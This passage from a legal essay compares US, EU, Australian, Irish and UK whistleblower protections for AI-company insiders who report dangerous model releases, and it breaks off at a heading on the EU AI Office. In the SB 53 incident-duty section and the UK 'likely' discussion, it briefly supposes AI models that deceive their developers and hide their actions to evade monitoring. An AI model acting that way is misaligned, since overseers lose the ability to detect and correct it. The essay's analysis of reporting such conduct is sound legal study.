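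His concern about cost is well founded, because the company writes the complaint and can leave out the facts that would show a confidential disclosure to a lawyer. But the text gives his reading only limited support. It provides that an individual shall not be held "liable", not that nobody may sue them. The comparison with police officers is also weaker than it seems, because courts generally treat qualified immunity as an affirmative defence too.

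A federal court in Pennsylvania made that last point in *Garcia v. Vertical Screen, Inc.* (2020). William Garcia had emailed company documents to his personal account a week before the company fired him. When he sued for discrimination, Vertical Screen counterclaimed over trade secrets and breach of his confidentiality agreement. Garcia said he had given the documents to his lawyers to pursue unpaid overtime. The court followed *Unum* and held that it was too early to decide whether he was immune, because the counterclaims didn't show what he had done with the documents. It also rejected an argument based on the missing notice, because the only penalty for omitting it is the loss of extra damages and fees. The contract counterclaim had survived an earlier motion to dismiss.

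Wendy Christian did get a trade-secret counterclaim dismissed at this stage. She had sued Lannett, a pharmaceutical company, for sex and disability discrimination after it fired her in 2015. She had kept company documents and later produced more than 22,000 pages of them in the lawsuit, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw (2018). Lannett counterclaimed under the DTSA. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), the court held that the immunity applied because the alleged misappropriation took place during court-ordered document production, according to Crowell & Moring.

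*Christian* and *Unum* are easy to reconcile. In *Christian*, Lannett's counterclaim concerned a disclosure made during a lawsuit, so the judge already knew who had received the documents and why. In *Unum*, the judge had only Loftus's account. *Christian* is also unusual because the plaintiff took the documents before the DTSA existed.

These trial-court decisions don't bind other judges, but they suggest that an insider will usually have to prove immunity and that the case will usually continue past the first motion to dismiss. The insider can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by submitting a sworn statement and the message sent to the official. Immunity would be much easier to prove with a short memo to one named official than with boxes of documents like Loftus's.

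### The step at which the tester's memo fails

The tester is an individual and sends the memo privately to a government regulator, which meets the first two conditions. The memo fails the third because its purpose is to warn about a danger and the tester knows of no law the company broke.

An honest memo may weaken the tester's claim to immunity. If the tester writes "I don't believe this release is illegal, but it is extremely dangerous", the company can use that sentence to show that the immunity doesn't apply. The tester would have a better chance if the memo also said that the company might have lied about the test results, even if that proved wrong.

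The result looks strange beside *Garcia*. An employee who thinks the company owes them $400 in overtime can be immune for confidentially giving a lawyer trade secrets that bear on the claim, while an employee who sends a regulator evidence of a possible mass killing can have no immunity if they don't suspect a violation of law.

Seeing a lawyer first would reduce the risk. The tester could describe the problem in general terms, without any scores, and ask which laws might apply. If the lawyer identifies a possible violation, the tester can share the scores to investigate it, and the lawyer can pass the evidence to an official. If the lawyer finds none, the tester hasn't yet disclosed a secret.

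### Suspecting a breach of a disclosure duty

A lawyer would probably look first at what the company has told the public and the government, because lying about the model may be illegal even if releasing it is lawful.

SB 53 is the law most likely to supply the suspected violation that the DTSA immunity requires. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists the law's main duties. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage them. Developers must publish a report on each new model before deployment and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The immunity covers suspected violations of state law, so an insider who reports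 a suspected breach of any of these duties could defeat a federal trade-secret claim.

How much the tester can report depends largely on the framework's wording. Suppose the company has promised in its framework not to release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons unless the model's safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. If the company releases the model even though the tester's scores show that the safeguards failed, the tester can report a suspected breach of the framework, with the scores as evidence. If the company has promised only to "consider" such results before release, the tester has much less to report. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, although regulators and customers may push them to be more specific.

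The company's public statements may give the tester another route to immunity. If the company's report says the new model offers no meaningful help with biological weapons, the scores contradict it. The company could reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which SB 53 allows as an exception. The tester doesn't have to win that argument to be immune, because the law may have protected the memo once the tester suspected a false statement.

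The incident duty helps less, because most critical safety incidents involve harm that has already happened. But if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt. The researcher from the earlier example, who found that a company's models sometimes hide their actions, might be able to use this rule. If the company hasn't told the state after 15 days, the researcher can report a suspected violation and include the evidence of deception.

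These duties will probably not help with the conventional-explosives model or the chatbot that contributes to 400 separate deaths, because both fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also leaves out smaller developers. As of January 2026, LawAI knew of only two publicly confirmed frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI met the revenue threshold for the stricter duties.

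Other states may add to the list. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* grouped Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws when the bill was still awaiting the governor's signature. An employee in California can suspect a company of breaking New York's rules if those rules apply to the company.

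Securities and consumer-protection laws are broader because they aren't limited to catastrophic risks. An AI company that tells investors its chatbot has passed every safety test, when its staff have linked the chatbot to deaths, may be committing securities fraud. The same claim in an advertisement may deceive consumers. The tester in the explosives case could look for a similar false statement, but may find none to report if the company has said nothing about explosives.

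The lawsuit that four non-profits filed in November 2026 goes much further. It argues that building uncontrollable AI is an unlawful business practice, and if a court agrees, many hazards that now seem lawful would become violations. Until then, an insider could claim to suspect a violation on the same theory, and a court would have to decide whether the suspicion is real or just a legal argument made to get the immunity.

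Every attempt to use a disclosure duty faces the problem that the immunity requires the insider's purpose to be "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation. The tester mainly wants to stop a biological attack, and the company will say that the false statement was an excuse. The best reply is that people often report violations because of the danger those violations create. An employee who reports illegal dumping usually cares more about the drinking water than about the permit. The memo should still focus on the violation and use the danger to explain why it matters. Disclosing a trade secret that doesn't help show the violation, such as a detailed method for defeating the safeguards, would be harder to defend.

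Disclosure duties are most likely to help when the company has concealed the danger, which is when the public most needs an insider. If the company publishes the bad scores, the tester has no violation to report, but the regulator can already read them.

### Disclosure duties in the federal FRONTIER Act

Congress could create more duties of this kind. Representative Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

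According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, very large developers would have to have a licensed outside organisation assess them at least every six months. They would have to give the assessors timely access to unredacted materials and respond to the findings within 14 days. The bill would also create a confidential way to report critical safety incidents to the government.

The access duty could help the tester a great deal. Suppose the company shows the assessors how the model performs with its safeguards on but withholds the scores from tests that bypassed them. The tester could report this as a suspected violation even if the company had made no public statement about biological weapons.

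The bill would also let the government order restrictions on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, disobeying such an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Evidence that a company is ignoring an order clearly concerns a violation. But the government may need the tester's memo earlier, to decide whether to issue the order, and at that point the company may not have broken any rule.

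The July version would also stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk obligations on developers. Future insiders could then have fewer state duties to cite, though the sponsors have since been revising the bill.

### The trade-secret exception in California Labor Code 1102.5

An insider who finds a violation may still lose their job. An engineer whom SB 53's danger test doesn't cover has to rely on section 1102.5, but subdivision (g) exempts employers' rules that protect the confidentiality of "trade secret information" and actions that employers take against employees who violate that confidentiality. The same exemption applies to information under lawyer-client and physician-patient privilege.

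Suppose an engineer sends the Attorney General a trade secret that proves the company lied about its safeguards. The DTSA immunity should defeat a trade-secret suit. The company can still fire the engineer for disclosing the secret and argue that section 1102.5 doesn't apply. If that argument succeeds, the engineer is immune from liability but has no claim under section 1102.5 for the lost job. The tester has the reverse problem under SB 53.

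The engineer could reply that a disclosure federal law expressly allows doesn't breach confidentiality. This is reasonable because the official has to keep the secret too. The company would answer that Congress limited liability and left the rules on dismissal to the states. The engineer could avoid the dispute by reporting the false statement without the trade secret and letting the Attorney General demand the evidence from the company.

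The tester is in a better position than the engineer because SB 53's protection for covered employees has no trade-secret exception. The tester should therefore rely on that protection where possible. The exception in section 1102.5(g) matters most for the engineer and anyone else outside SB 53's definition of a covered employee.

### The common-law privilege for public health and safety

Judges had their own exception to trade-secret liability before Congress created the DTSA immunity. The best-known statement of it is in the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, a 1995 summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under comment c to section 40, whether a person has a privilege to disclose someone else's trade secret depends on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person acquired the information.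 Courts are likely to recognise the privilege for information relevant to public health or safety, or to crimes and other wrongs.

The comment lists safety separately from crime, so the tester doesn't need to find a violation. Each factor also favors the tester. The scores concern a weapon that could kill many people, the memo is meant to prevent that, and the tester obtained the scores through their job. Sending the memo confidentially strengthens the case. A tester who posted the scores online would have a much weaker case, particularly if the scores helped someone misuse the model.

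The Restatement isn't a statute, so a judge can ignore it. Even a judge who follows it will weigh the circumstances only after the company has sued. Menell saw this uncertainty as one of the reasons Congress acted.

The privilege is weaker against a federal claim. The company would argue that Congress wrote a specific immunity for reports of suspected violations and deliberately left out reports of dangers. The tester would answer that Congress was trying to help whistleblowers and gave no sign that it meant to abolish an older defence. Both arguments are plausible, so a company that can choose between federal and state law has a reason to bring the federal claim.

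Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, contrast trade-secret law's origins in marketplace disputes with companies' newer attempts to use it to keep information from the public. This gives the tester some support, because a regulator who reads the tester's memo doesn't compete with the company, and a claim over that memo is therefore far from the law's original purpose. A judge might find this argument persuasive, but the tester would take a serious risk by relying on it.

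### Adding dangers to the federal immunity

Congress could make these arguments unnecessary by extending the immunity to confidential reports of serious dangers. The tester's memo would then qualify even if the lab had not broken its framework or made a false statement.

Menell's argument about confidentiality also applies to the tester. Whether or not the release was illegal, a regulator who receives the scores has the same duty to protect them, and competitors learn nothing. The company therefore loses no more from a report of lawful danger than from a report of a crime.

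Menell's argument about law enforcement is harder to extend to reports of lawful hazards. He describes whistleblowers as people who help the government enforce the law, and points to statutes that let them sue on its behalf. A report of a lawful hazard may leave the government with nothing to enforce, and the company could fairly object to giving up control of its secrets if officials can do nothing with them. But officials can act on a warning without enforcing a law, for example by asking the company to delay a release, preparing hospitals for an attack or proposing a new rule. They can also discover a violation that the insider didn't know about.

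Companies would also worry about the number of reports. Almost every large AI company employs people who think some of its work is dangerous, and an extended immunity would let more of them send confidential files to the government. Congress could partly address this concern by limiting the immunity to reports of specific and serious dangers and keeping the existing rule that the disclosure must have no purpose other than reporting.

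If only the words about suspected violations changed, the company could still sue the tester for breaching an NDA, and could still fire them unless another law prohibited it. The contract claim matters in particular because it can survive while the parties are still arguing about whether the documents contain trade secrets, as it did in *Garcia*.

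## Laws outside the United States that protect reports of lawful conduct

Several countries free whistleblowers from liability, and some do so even when the reported danger breaks no law. American insiders usually can't rely on these foreign laws, because a US court hearing a US trade-secret claim doesn't have to apply them. Congress could copy them, however. To compare these laws, suppose the tester does the same job in each country and sends the memo to an official allowed by local law to receive it.

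### The EU whistleblower directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, public health and network security. Article 5 defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the EU's rules. This definition can cover lawful conduct, but an insider still has to identify a rule whose purpose the company has defeated. Member states must achieve the directive's aims through their own laws, so an insider in France relies on the French version.

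The insider needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the directive's scope. A tester who reasonably but wrongly thinks a rule applies to the company's model is still protected.

Under Article 21, a person who reports under the directive does not breach any restriction on disclosure and incurs no "liability of any kind" for the report, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the report was necessary to reveal a breach. The tester could include the evaluation scores, since an official can't check the warning without them, but a revenue forecast in the same memo might not be necessary. The immunity covers claims including defamation, copyright, secrecy, data protection and trade secrets, and the insider can rely on the report to ask a court to dismiss the case. The DTSA immunity expressly covers only trade-secret claims.

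Article 21 also protects the insider from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. If the tester emailed the scores to a personal account in breach of company policy, the company could not recover damages for the breach. A tester who broke into a colleague's account could still face prosecution.

The directive covers contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects organisations that the reporting person works for, so a non-profit testing group could be protected along with the evaluator who wrote the report. If a company fires a worker after they make a report, it must prove that it had another good reason. Member states must penalise both vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers and knowingly false reports. The rules on classified information and lawyer-client privilege still apply, so an insider at a defence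 contractor might get no immunity for a report containing classified test results.

Insiders can also be protected when they disclose publicly, including to the press, if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, advise against copying this in the United States because it would be unprecedented there. That is largely true for private companies, but the law for federal employees already protected one of Teresa Chambers's statements to a newspaper.

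### The AI Act and hazards it does not prohibit

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the whistleblower directive to reports of "infringements" of the Act. Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. Protection against retaliation began that day, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* and the European Commission in eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An engineer who reported an infringement before then did not automatically have this protection. The guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to implement it.

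In the EU, releasing the tester's model may be unlawful. Companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among these. A company that releases such a model knowing that its safeguards fail has probably breached that duty. The tester can therefore report a suspected infringement and claim immunity under Article 21 without meeting any danger test.

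The tester's case is harder to make if the model falls below the Act's computing threshold. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. If a company trains a specialised biology model with far less computing power, and the model gives the same help with a weapon, the duty to address systemic risks doesn't apply unless the Commission designates the model. Without that designation, the tester would have to argue that the release defeats the Act's purpose.

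Whether that argument works depends on why the conduct is lawful:

- **The company has evaded a rule.** It might split one training run between two subsidiaries so that neither appears to cross the threshold. This is the clearest case, because the directive's preamble explains that the purpose test is aimed at abusive practices that look lawful in form.
- **The rule has a gap.** The small biology model poses the kind of risk that the systemic-risk rules were meant to reduce. The company would answer that the threshold is part of the rule, and that staying below it honestly isn't an abuse. The tester's case would be much stronger if the company had hidden its test results to avoid designation.
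- **Lawmakers chose to leave the conduct alone.** The Act excludes AI used solely for military purposes, so a dangerous military system can hardly defeat the purpose of rules that were never meant to cover it.

Delayed rules probably belong with the deliberate exclusions. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that a 2026 amendment moved the duties for many high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to December 2027. An engineer who finds today that an AI system could contaminate a city's water can't easily argue that the operator is defeating rules that lawmakers have postponed. The engineer might still be protected for reporting a breach of the EU's existing rules on public health or the environment.

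A company could also object that the purpose test doesn't apply to the AI Act because Article 87 mentions only "infringements". An insider could answer that Article 87 brings in the whole directive, including its definition of a breach. I find the insider's reading better, but it doesn't create a general danger test. It helps most when a company manipulates the rules, and much less when a company does something dangerous that the rules don't address.

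The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, has an anonymous reporting tool (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). A California employee who uses the tool can't assume that Article 21 would defeat a lawsuit in California.

### The EU's exception for trade secrets

The EU's separate law on trade secrets has a more broadly worded exception for whistleblowers. Under Article 5, a court must dismiss a trade-secret claim if the person acted to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in order to protect the general public interest. Because the article lists misconduct and wrongdoing as well as illegal activity, they can presumably include lawful conduct.

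The tester could argue that knowingly releasing a model that helps people build biological weapons is misconduct. This would be harder to argue about a company that discovered a danger, told its customers and was still working on a fix, because "misconduct" implies that somebody behaved badly. A danger test would depend instead on the risk to the public. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), courts may also make an exception for someone who had every reason to believe in good faith that they met the criteria. This could help the tester if the company's conduct turned out to be less serious than it seemed.

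The exception was controversial. Abazi (2016) writes that the Commission's original proposal showed little regard for whistleblowers, and that the European Parliament pushed for stronger exceptions. In BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016), German industry and employers' federations complained that the resulting protection for whistleblowers was too strong.

It protects the tester from fewer consequences than Article 21 does. It defeats claims for the trade-secret remedies in that directive, but it does not stop a company from firing the tester and gives no general immunity from contract claims or prosecution.

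### *Halet v. Luxembourg*

The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than EU legislation in recognising reports of lawful conduct. The court, which is separate from the EU, decides whether countries have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 states, including Ireland and the United Kingdom. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression.

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Luxembourg. PwC prepared tax returns for multinational companies and obtained advance rulings from the tax authorities on how they would tax planned transactions. The arrangements were legal in Luxembourg and often left the companies paying very little tax. In 2010 an auditor who was leaving PwC copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents, which he later gave to a journalist. A French television programme used them in May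 2012.

After seeing the programme, Halet offered the journalist more material. In late 2012 he handed over 14 tax returns and two covering letters, some of which appeared in a second programme in 2013. In November 2014 a group of journalists published his 16 documents alongside thousands of pages from the auditor, and the affair became known as LuxLeaks.

PwC identified Halet and dismissed him. In a settlement, it limited its claim for damages to one euro but obtained permission to register a €10 million mortgage on his assets. Luxembourg also prosecuted him. In 2016 a court convicted him of offences including theft from his employer and breach of professional secrecy, fined him €1,000 and gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence. An appeal court removed the prison sentence and kept the fine.

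The appeal court agreed that the documents were genuine, that Halet had acted in good faith and that the media were his only realistic option. It upheld the conviction mainly because his documents added little to what the auditor had already revealed, so the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest. A seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in 2021. Halet then asked the court's 17-judge Grand Chamber for a new decision, and it ruled for him by 12 votes to 5 in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

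The court considered six criteria, which it had first set out in a 2008 case from Moldova:

1. whether the whistleblower had other channels for the disclosure;
2. the public interest in the information;
3. whether the information was authentic;
4. the harm that the disclosure caused;
5. whether the whistleblower acted in good faith;
6. the severity of the punishment.

Public interest is the most important criterion for reports of a lawful hazard. The court held that Article 10 can protect reports of conduct that is legal but "reprehensible", and could also protect some information that sparks a public debate about whether the public interest has been harmed. The European Audiovisual Observatory calls the court's treatment of this criterion its most innovative change to the older test. Illegality still matters, because the public interest is generally greatest in reports of unlawful conduct,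 smaller for reprehensible conduct and smallest for conduct that is merely controversial.

The lawfulness of the tax arrangements helped Halet justify going directly outside the company. Whistleblowers should normally go to a superior or another competent authority first. But PwC was doing its normal, legal business, so Halet had no wrongdoing to ask his managers to stop. The court held that in such a case an insider may go directly to an outside recipient, including the media where necessary.

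The court widened its test of harm, to Halet's disadvantage, by counting the damage to PwC's clients and the public interest in preventing theft and preserving professional secrecy, as well as the damage to PwC. It still found that the public interest in the disclosures outweighed these harms. The tax returns of famous companies helped ordinary people understand a technical subject, and a debate already under way could still benefit from new evidence. The court held that even a €1,000 fine was disproportionate because a conviction could deter other whistleblowers. It ordered Luxembourg to pay Halet €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs.

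The tester would do well under these criteria. A biological attack is more serious than low taxes, the scores are genuine, and the tester went first to managers and then confidentially to an official, which does much less harm than publishing the scores. The company would argue that releasing the model was a reasonable business decision and not reprehensible, but the tester's earlier warning makes that harder to believe.

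Four of the dissenting judges objected that the new standard was too vague. They wrote that it is fairly easy to say what is illegal and much harder to say what is legal but reprehensible, and that almost anything can spark a debate. They accepted, though, that Halet had revealed reprehensible conduct. Their objection is also sound from an insider's point of view. When Halet gave the documents to the journalist, he could not have known how the judges would weigh them, and he won more than ten years later. Article 10 also binds states, so the tester would use it against a prosecution or ask a court to respect it when deciding the company's lawsuit. This protection is less secure than an immunity with fixed conditions.

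### Australia's Corporations Act

Australia's Corporations Act 2001 covers reports of dangerous conduct and gives whistleblowers immunity. Under section 1317AA, a person can report conduct that they have reasonable grounds to suspect "represents a danger to the public or the financial system". This ground is separate from the listed offences, so the conduct need not be illegal. The Act also covers "misconduct, or an improper state of affairs or circumstances". Employees, former employees and suppliers qualify, including unpaid suppliers of services, so an outside evaluator could be protected too.

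Section 1317AB removes civil, criminal and administrative liability for making the disclosure, including disciplinary action. It also bars anyone from enforcing a contractual or other remedy against the person because of the disclosure, so a trade-secret claim over the memo should fail along with the NDA claim.

Australia's list of recipients is less suitable for reports of AI dangers. The main outside recipients are the companies regulator and the regulator of banks and insurers, and neither specialises in biological weapons. The tester might lose the immunity by sending a memo to the health department. Inside the company, the tester would have to tell a director, a senior manager or someone else authorised to receive reports, and an immediate supervisor might not count.

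An insider can go to a journalist or a member of parliament in an emergency, but only after reporting to a regulator and giving it written notice. The insider must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information concerns a substantial and imminent danger to health, safety or the environment, and may disclose only what is necessary to explain the danger. The tester could probably describe what the model does but not publish the method for bypassing its safeguards.

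### Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act

Ireland's law matters because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Dublin. The Protected Disclosures Act 2014 protects a worker who reasonably believes that the information they report tends to show a "relevant wrongdoing". Despite the name, this includes danger to the health or safety of any individual, whether it has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. Ireland amended the Act in 2022 to implement the EU directive but kept this category, which the directive doesn't require.

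The list excludes matters that it is the worker's or employer's function to detect, unless they involve an act or omission by the employer. The exclusion might apply if a safety tester reported that a rival's model was dangerous, but it would not apply if the tester reported their own company for releasing a model against their advice.

Section 14 bars civil claims over a protected disclosure but treats defamation separately. Under section 15, a worker prosecuted for an offence that restricts disclosure has a defence if the disclosure was protected or the worker reasonably believed it was. Section 23 voids any agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure, so the tester doesn't need to persuade a judge that public policy outweighs the NDA.

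To receive this protection for an outside report, the tester would normally send the report to an official designated for that subject or to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who can pass it on. The tester would also need to reasonably believe that the information was substantially true.

### The United Kingdom's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The UK has almost the same danger test but no general immunity. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which amended the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. An employer may not dismiss the worker or subject them to other detriment for a protected disclosure. Any part of an agreement that would prevent the disclosure is void.

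The company's contract claim should therefore fail. But British trade-secret law rests largely on the duty of confidence, which can exist without a contract. If the company sues for breach of that duty, the tester has to rely on a public-interest defence developed by judges.

The defence can cover lawful conduct. In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984), two former employees of a maker of police breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal refused to stop publication, even though the company had done nothing wrong, because an inaccurate machine could lead to wrongful convictions. The tester could make a similar argument about a dangerous model. A court would still weigh confidentiality against the public interest in each case, as American judges do under the Restatement.

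A disclosure also loses the Act's protection if making it is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Acts. An unpaid evaluator might have no protection from retaliation, because the Act covers "workers" and usually requires some kind of working contract.

The word "likely", which also appears in Ireland's law, could be a problem for the researcher who sees a 1% chance of a catastrophe in five years. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2003), a British employment appeal tribunal held that a "likely" breach of a legal duty was one more probable than not. If courts read the danger test in the same way, the researcher can't rely on the forecast alone. But the test requires only that people are likely to be endangered, not that they are likely to die, so the researcher could argue that a system that hides its actions from its supervisors already endangers people.

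### The tester's memo under each law

The table assumes that the tester is an employee, obtained the scores through ordinary work and sent them confidentially to a permitted recipient.

| Law | Does it cover the memo if the release was lawful? | Is the tester immune from liability? | Is dismissal prohibited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Only if the release defeats the purpose of an EU rule | Yes, for necessary disclosures | Yes |
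| EU trade-secrets directive | Yes, if the release is misconduct or wrongdoing | From trade-secret remedies only | No |
| European Convention, Article 10 | Yes, if the public interest outweighs the harm | Depends on the same balance | Depends on the same balance |
| Australia, Corporations Act | Yes, as a danger to the public | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland, Protected Disclosures Act | Yes, as a danger to health or safety | Yes for most civil claims; a defence to secrecy offences | Yes |
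| UK, Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes, as a danger to health or safety | No; the NDA term is void, but other claims depend on a judge-made defence | Yes |

Australia and Ireland therefore protect the tester from both dismissal and liability for reporting a lawful hazard, which American law doesn't do. Neither country requires a minimum number of deaths or a particular kind of weapon. The memo about conventional explosives, which SB 53 doesn't cover, would qualify in both countries, and a warning about the chatbot linked to 400 separate deaths probably would too. Ganz and Koch recommend that American legislation also combine both protections. They would protect reports of danger regardless of how the harm might occur, and give everyone who makes a protected report immunity from civil and criminal liability.

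### How often courts have tested the immunities

Courts have rarely ruled on these immunities, and hardly ever when someone at a private company reported dangerous but lawful conduct. Most whistleblower cases concern employment. In *Baranya v. Rosderra Irish Meats* (2021), a leading case on the Irish Act, Ireland's Supreme Court considered a meat worker's claim that his employer had dismissed him for complaining that his work caused him pain. In Australia, the coal company TerraCom received a A$7.5 million penalty in 2025 over its treatment of a whistleblower. Neither case decided whether a company could recover damages for a disclosed secret.

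The EU directive is also fairly new. Member states had until December 2021 to implement it, and several were late. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five of them to pay penalties for the delay, including €34 million from Germany, but those judgments didn't test Article 21. *Halet* did excuse a whistleblower from criminal liability, but by balancing interests under the Convention rather than applying a statutory immunity.

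The most informative test comes from Australia's law for public servants, which uses nearly the same words as the Corporations Act to remove liability for "making" a disclosure. Richard Boyle, a debt collector at the Australian Taxation Office, reported that his office was using its powers too aggressively against people who owed tax. Prosecutors charged him over how he had gathered his evidence, including by photographing taxpayers' information and secretly recording colleagues. He claimed immunity, but in 2024 the South Australian Court of Appeal held that the immunity covered the disclosure itself but not what he did to prepare it. Boyle pleaded guilty to four charges in 2025, and the judge released him on a good-behaviour bond without recording a conviction.

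A court could read the Corporations Act in the same way. The tester who opened the scores during ordinary work would face little risk under that reading, but one who photographed a confidential screen at night might be immune for sending the memo and still liable for taking the picture. The EU's wording avoids much of this problem because it also protects people for acquiring the information, unless the acquisition was itself a crime. It would not have protected Boyle if his recordings were criminal under the law that applied to him.

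## The office that receives the report

The laws described so far determine where the tester may send the memo, but most require little of the official who receives it. LawAI recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law create a designated channel, an office named in the law to receive such reports and keep their contents confidential. It suggests the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and, under the Biden administration, collected information from AI developers.

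### What the office has to do

The office first needs a safe way to receive the memo. An encrypted inbox is better than email because it lets officials ask the tester questions without learning the tester's name.

If only four people ran a test, an official who phones the company and reads out the scores has almost identified the source, even without giving a name. The official could instead ask for every biology evaluation from the past year, so that the company can't tell which one prompted the request. That works only if the office can demand documents or the company chooses to cooperate.

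Someone then has to judge whether the scores are alarming. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions might be dangerous if trained virologists answer 40, and unremarkable if the answers are in textbooks. Officials may want to repeat the test, which requires access to the model and people who know how to test it. Ganz and Koch therefore recommend that agencies receiving AI reports have their own technical experts or ready access to them.

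Finally, the office has to decide what to do about the report and tell the tester its decision. Ganz and Koch want fixed deadlines for acknowledging a report and giving substantive feedback, because people who expect nothing to happen tend not to report. They also recommend that agencies regularly publish anonymised figures on how many cases they receive, how the cases end and how long they take.

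### California's Attorney General

*Labor Code section 1102.7* (Public.Law) requires the Attorney General to run a whistleblower hotline for possible violations of law and of companies' fiduciary duties, and to refer calls to the appropriate authority for review. SB 53 lets covered employees use the hotline to report catastrophic dangers too. But if no law forbids the release of the tester's model, it isn't obvious which authority should receive the referral.

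The hotline offers some confidentiality. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* requires officials to protect the caller's identity, the employer's identity and the information itself "during the initial review", but doesn't specify what happens afterwards. In 2015 the Attorney General's office relied on this rule to refuse a public-records request, and a writer in the National Law Review objected that the office had left out the words about the initial review. The rule also refers to a "call", so it might not cover a memo sent by post.

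No law guarantees the tester an anonymous way to exchange messages with the Attorney General. LawAI writes that the state's external channels have no anonymity or confidentiality requirements, which slightly overstates the problem given the hotline rule.

The Attorney General may forward the memo to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Under the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the full text of SB 53, the office must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list does not include the tester's identity, so an official could comply with this clause by removing the method for bypassing the safeguards and leaving in the tester's name.

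If the memo shows that a large developer broke its published safety framework or made a false statement about catastrophic risk, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If the company did neither, SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to delay the release, and LawAI finds no clear mandate to intervene. The office could still question the company, alert other agencies or look for violations of more general laws.

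SB 53 also sets no deadline for the state to reply and does not require it to acknowledge the memo. Large developers, by contrast, must give monthly updates on internal reports.

### The Office of Emergency Services

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) collects reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. The reporting portal is on the page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose main job, according to Counsel Stack, is to reduce cyber incidents. That background would help officials understand the theft of model weights but would be of little use for virology.

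OES must review incident reports from developers and *may* review those from the public. The tester's memo describes a danger, not an incident, so it doesn't fit the form. LawAI notes that OES also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. Because OES is a government agency, an employee could report an actual violation to it under section 1102.5, but not a lawful hazard.

Neither office has published figures yet. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year on the employee reports the office has reviewed, and OES must report on incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists the first OES deadline but no filed report. Both reports must use anonymous, aggregated information, and the Attorney General must leave out details that would compromise an employee's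 confidentiality. There are so few frontier developers that even "one report about biological weapons" could give a company a clue to its source.

### Federal recipients

SB 53 allows reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term. LawAI thinks the term may not include members of Congress, so a covered employee who reports to a senator could lose SB 53's protection.

No federal office has clear authority over lawful dangers from AI models. The best recipient depends on what the tester wants:

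- **The Center for AI Standards and Innovation**, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It would understand the scores better than most agencies, but it can't order a company to wait.
- **The Federal Trade Commission** can require companies to answer detailed questions without first suspecting a violation. To stop the release, it would generally have to show that the company acted unfairly or deceptively.
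- **The FBI** can investigate someone who tries to build a weapon with the model. It has no general power to keep a lawful product off the market.
- **Congressional committees** can subpoena documents and question executives in public. They can't ban the release except by passing a law.

No federal office is known to publish a count of reports from AI insiders.

### The EU AI Office

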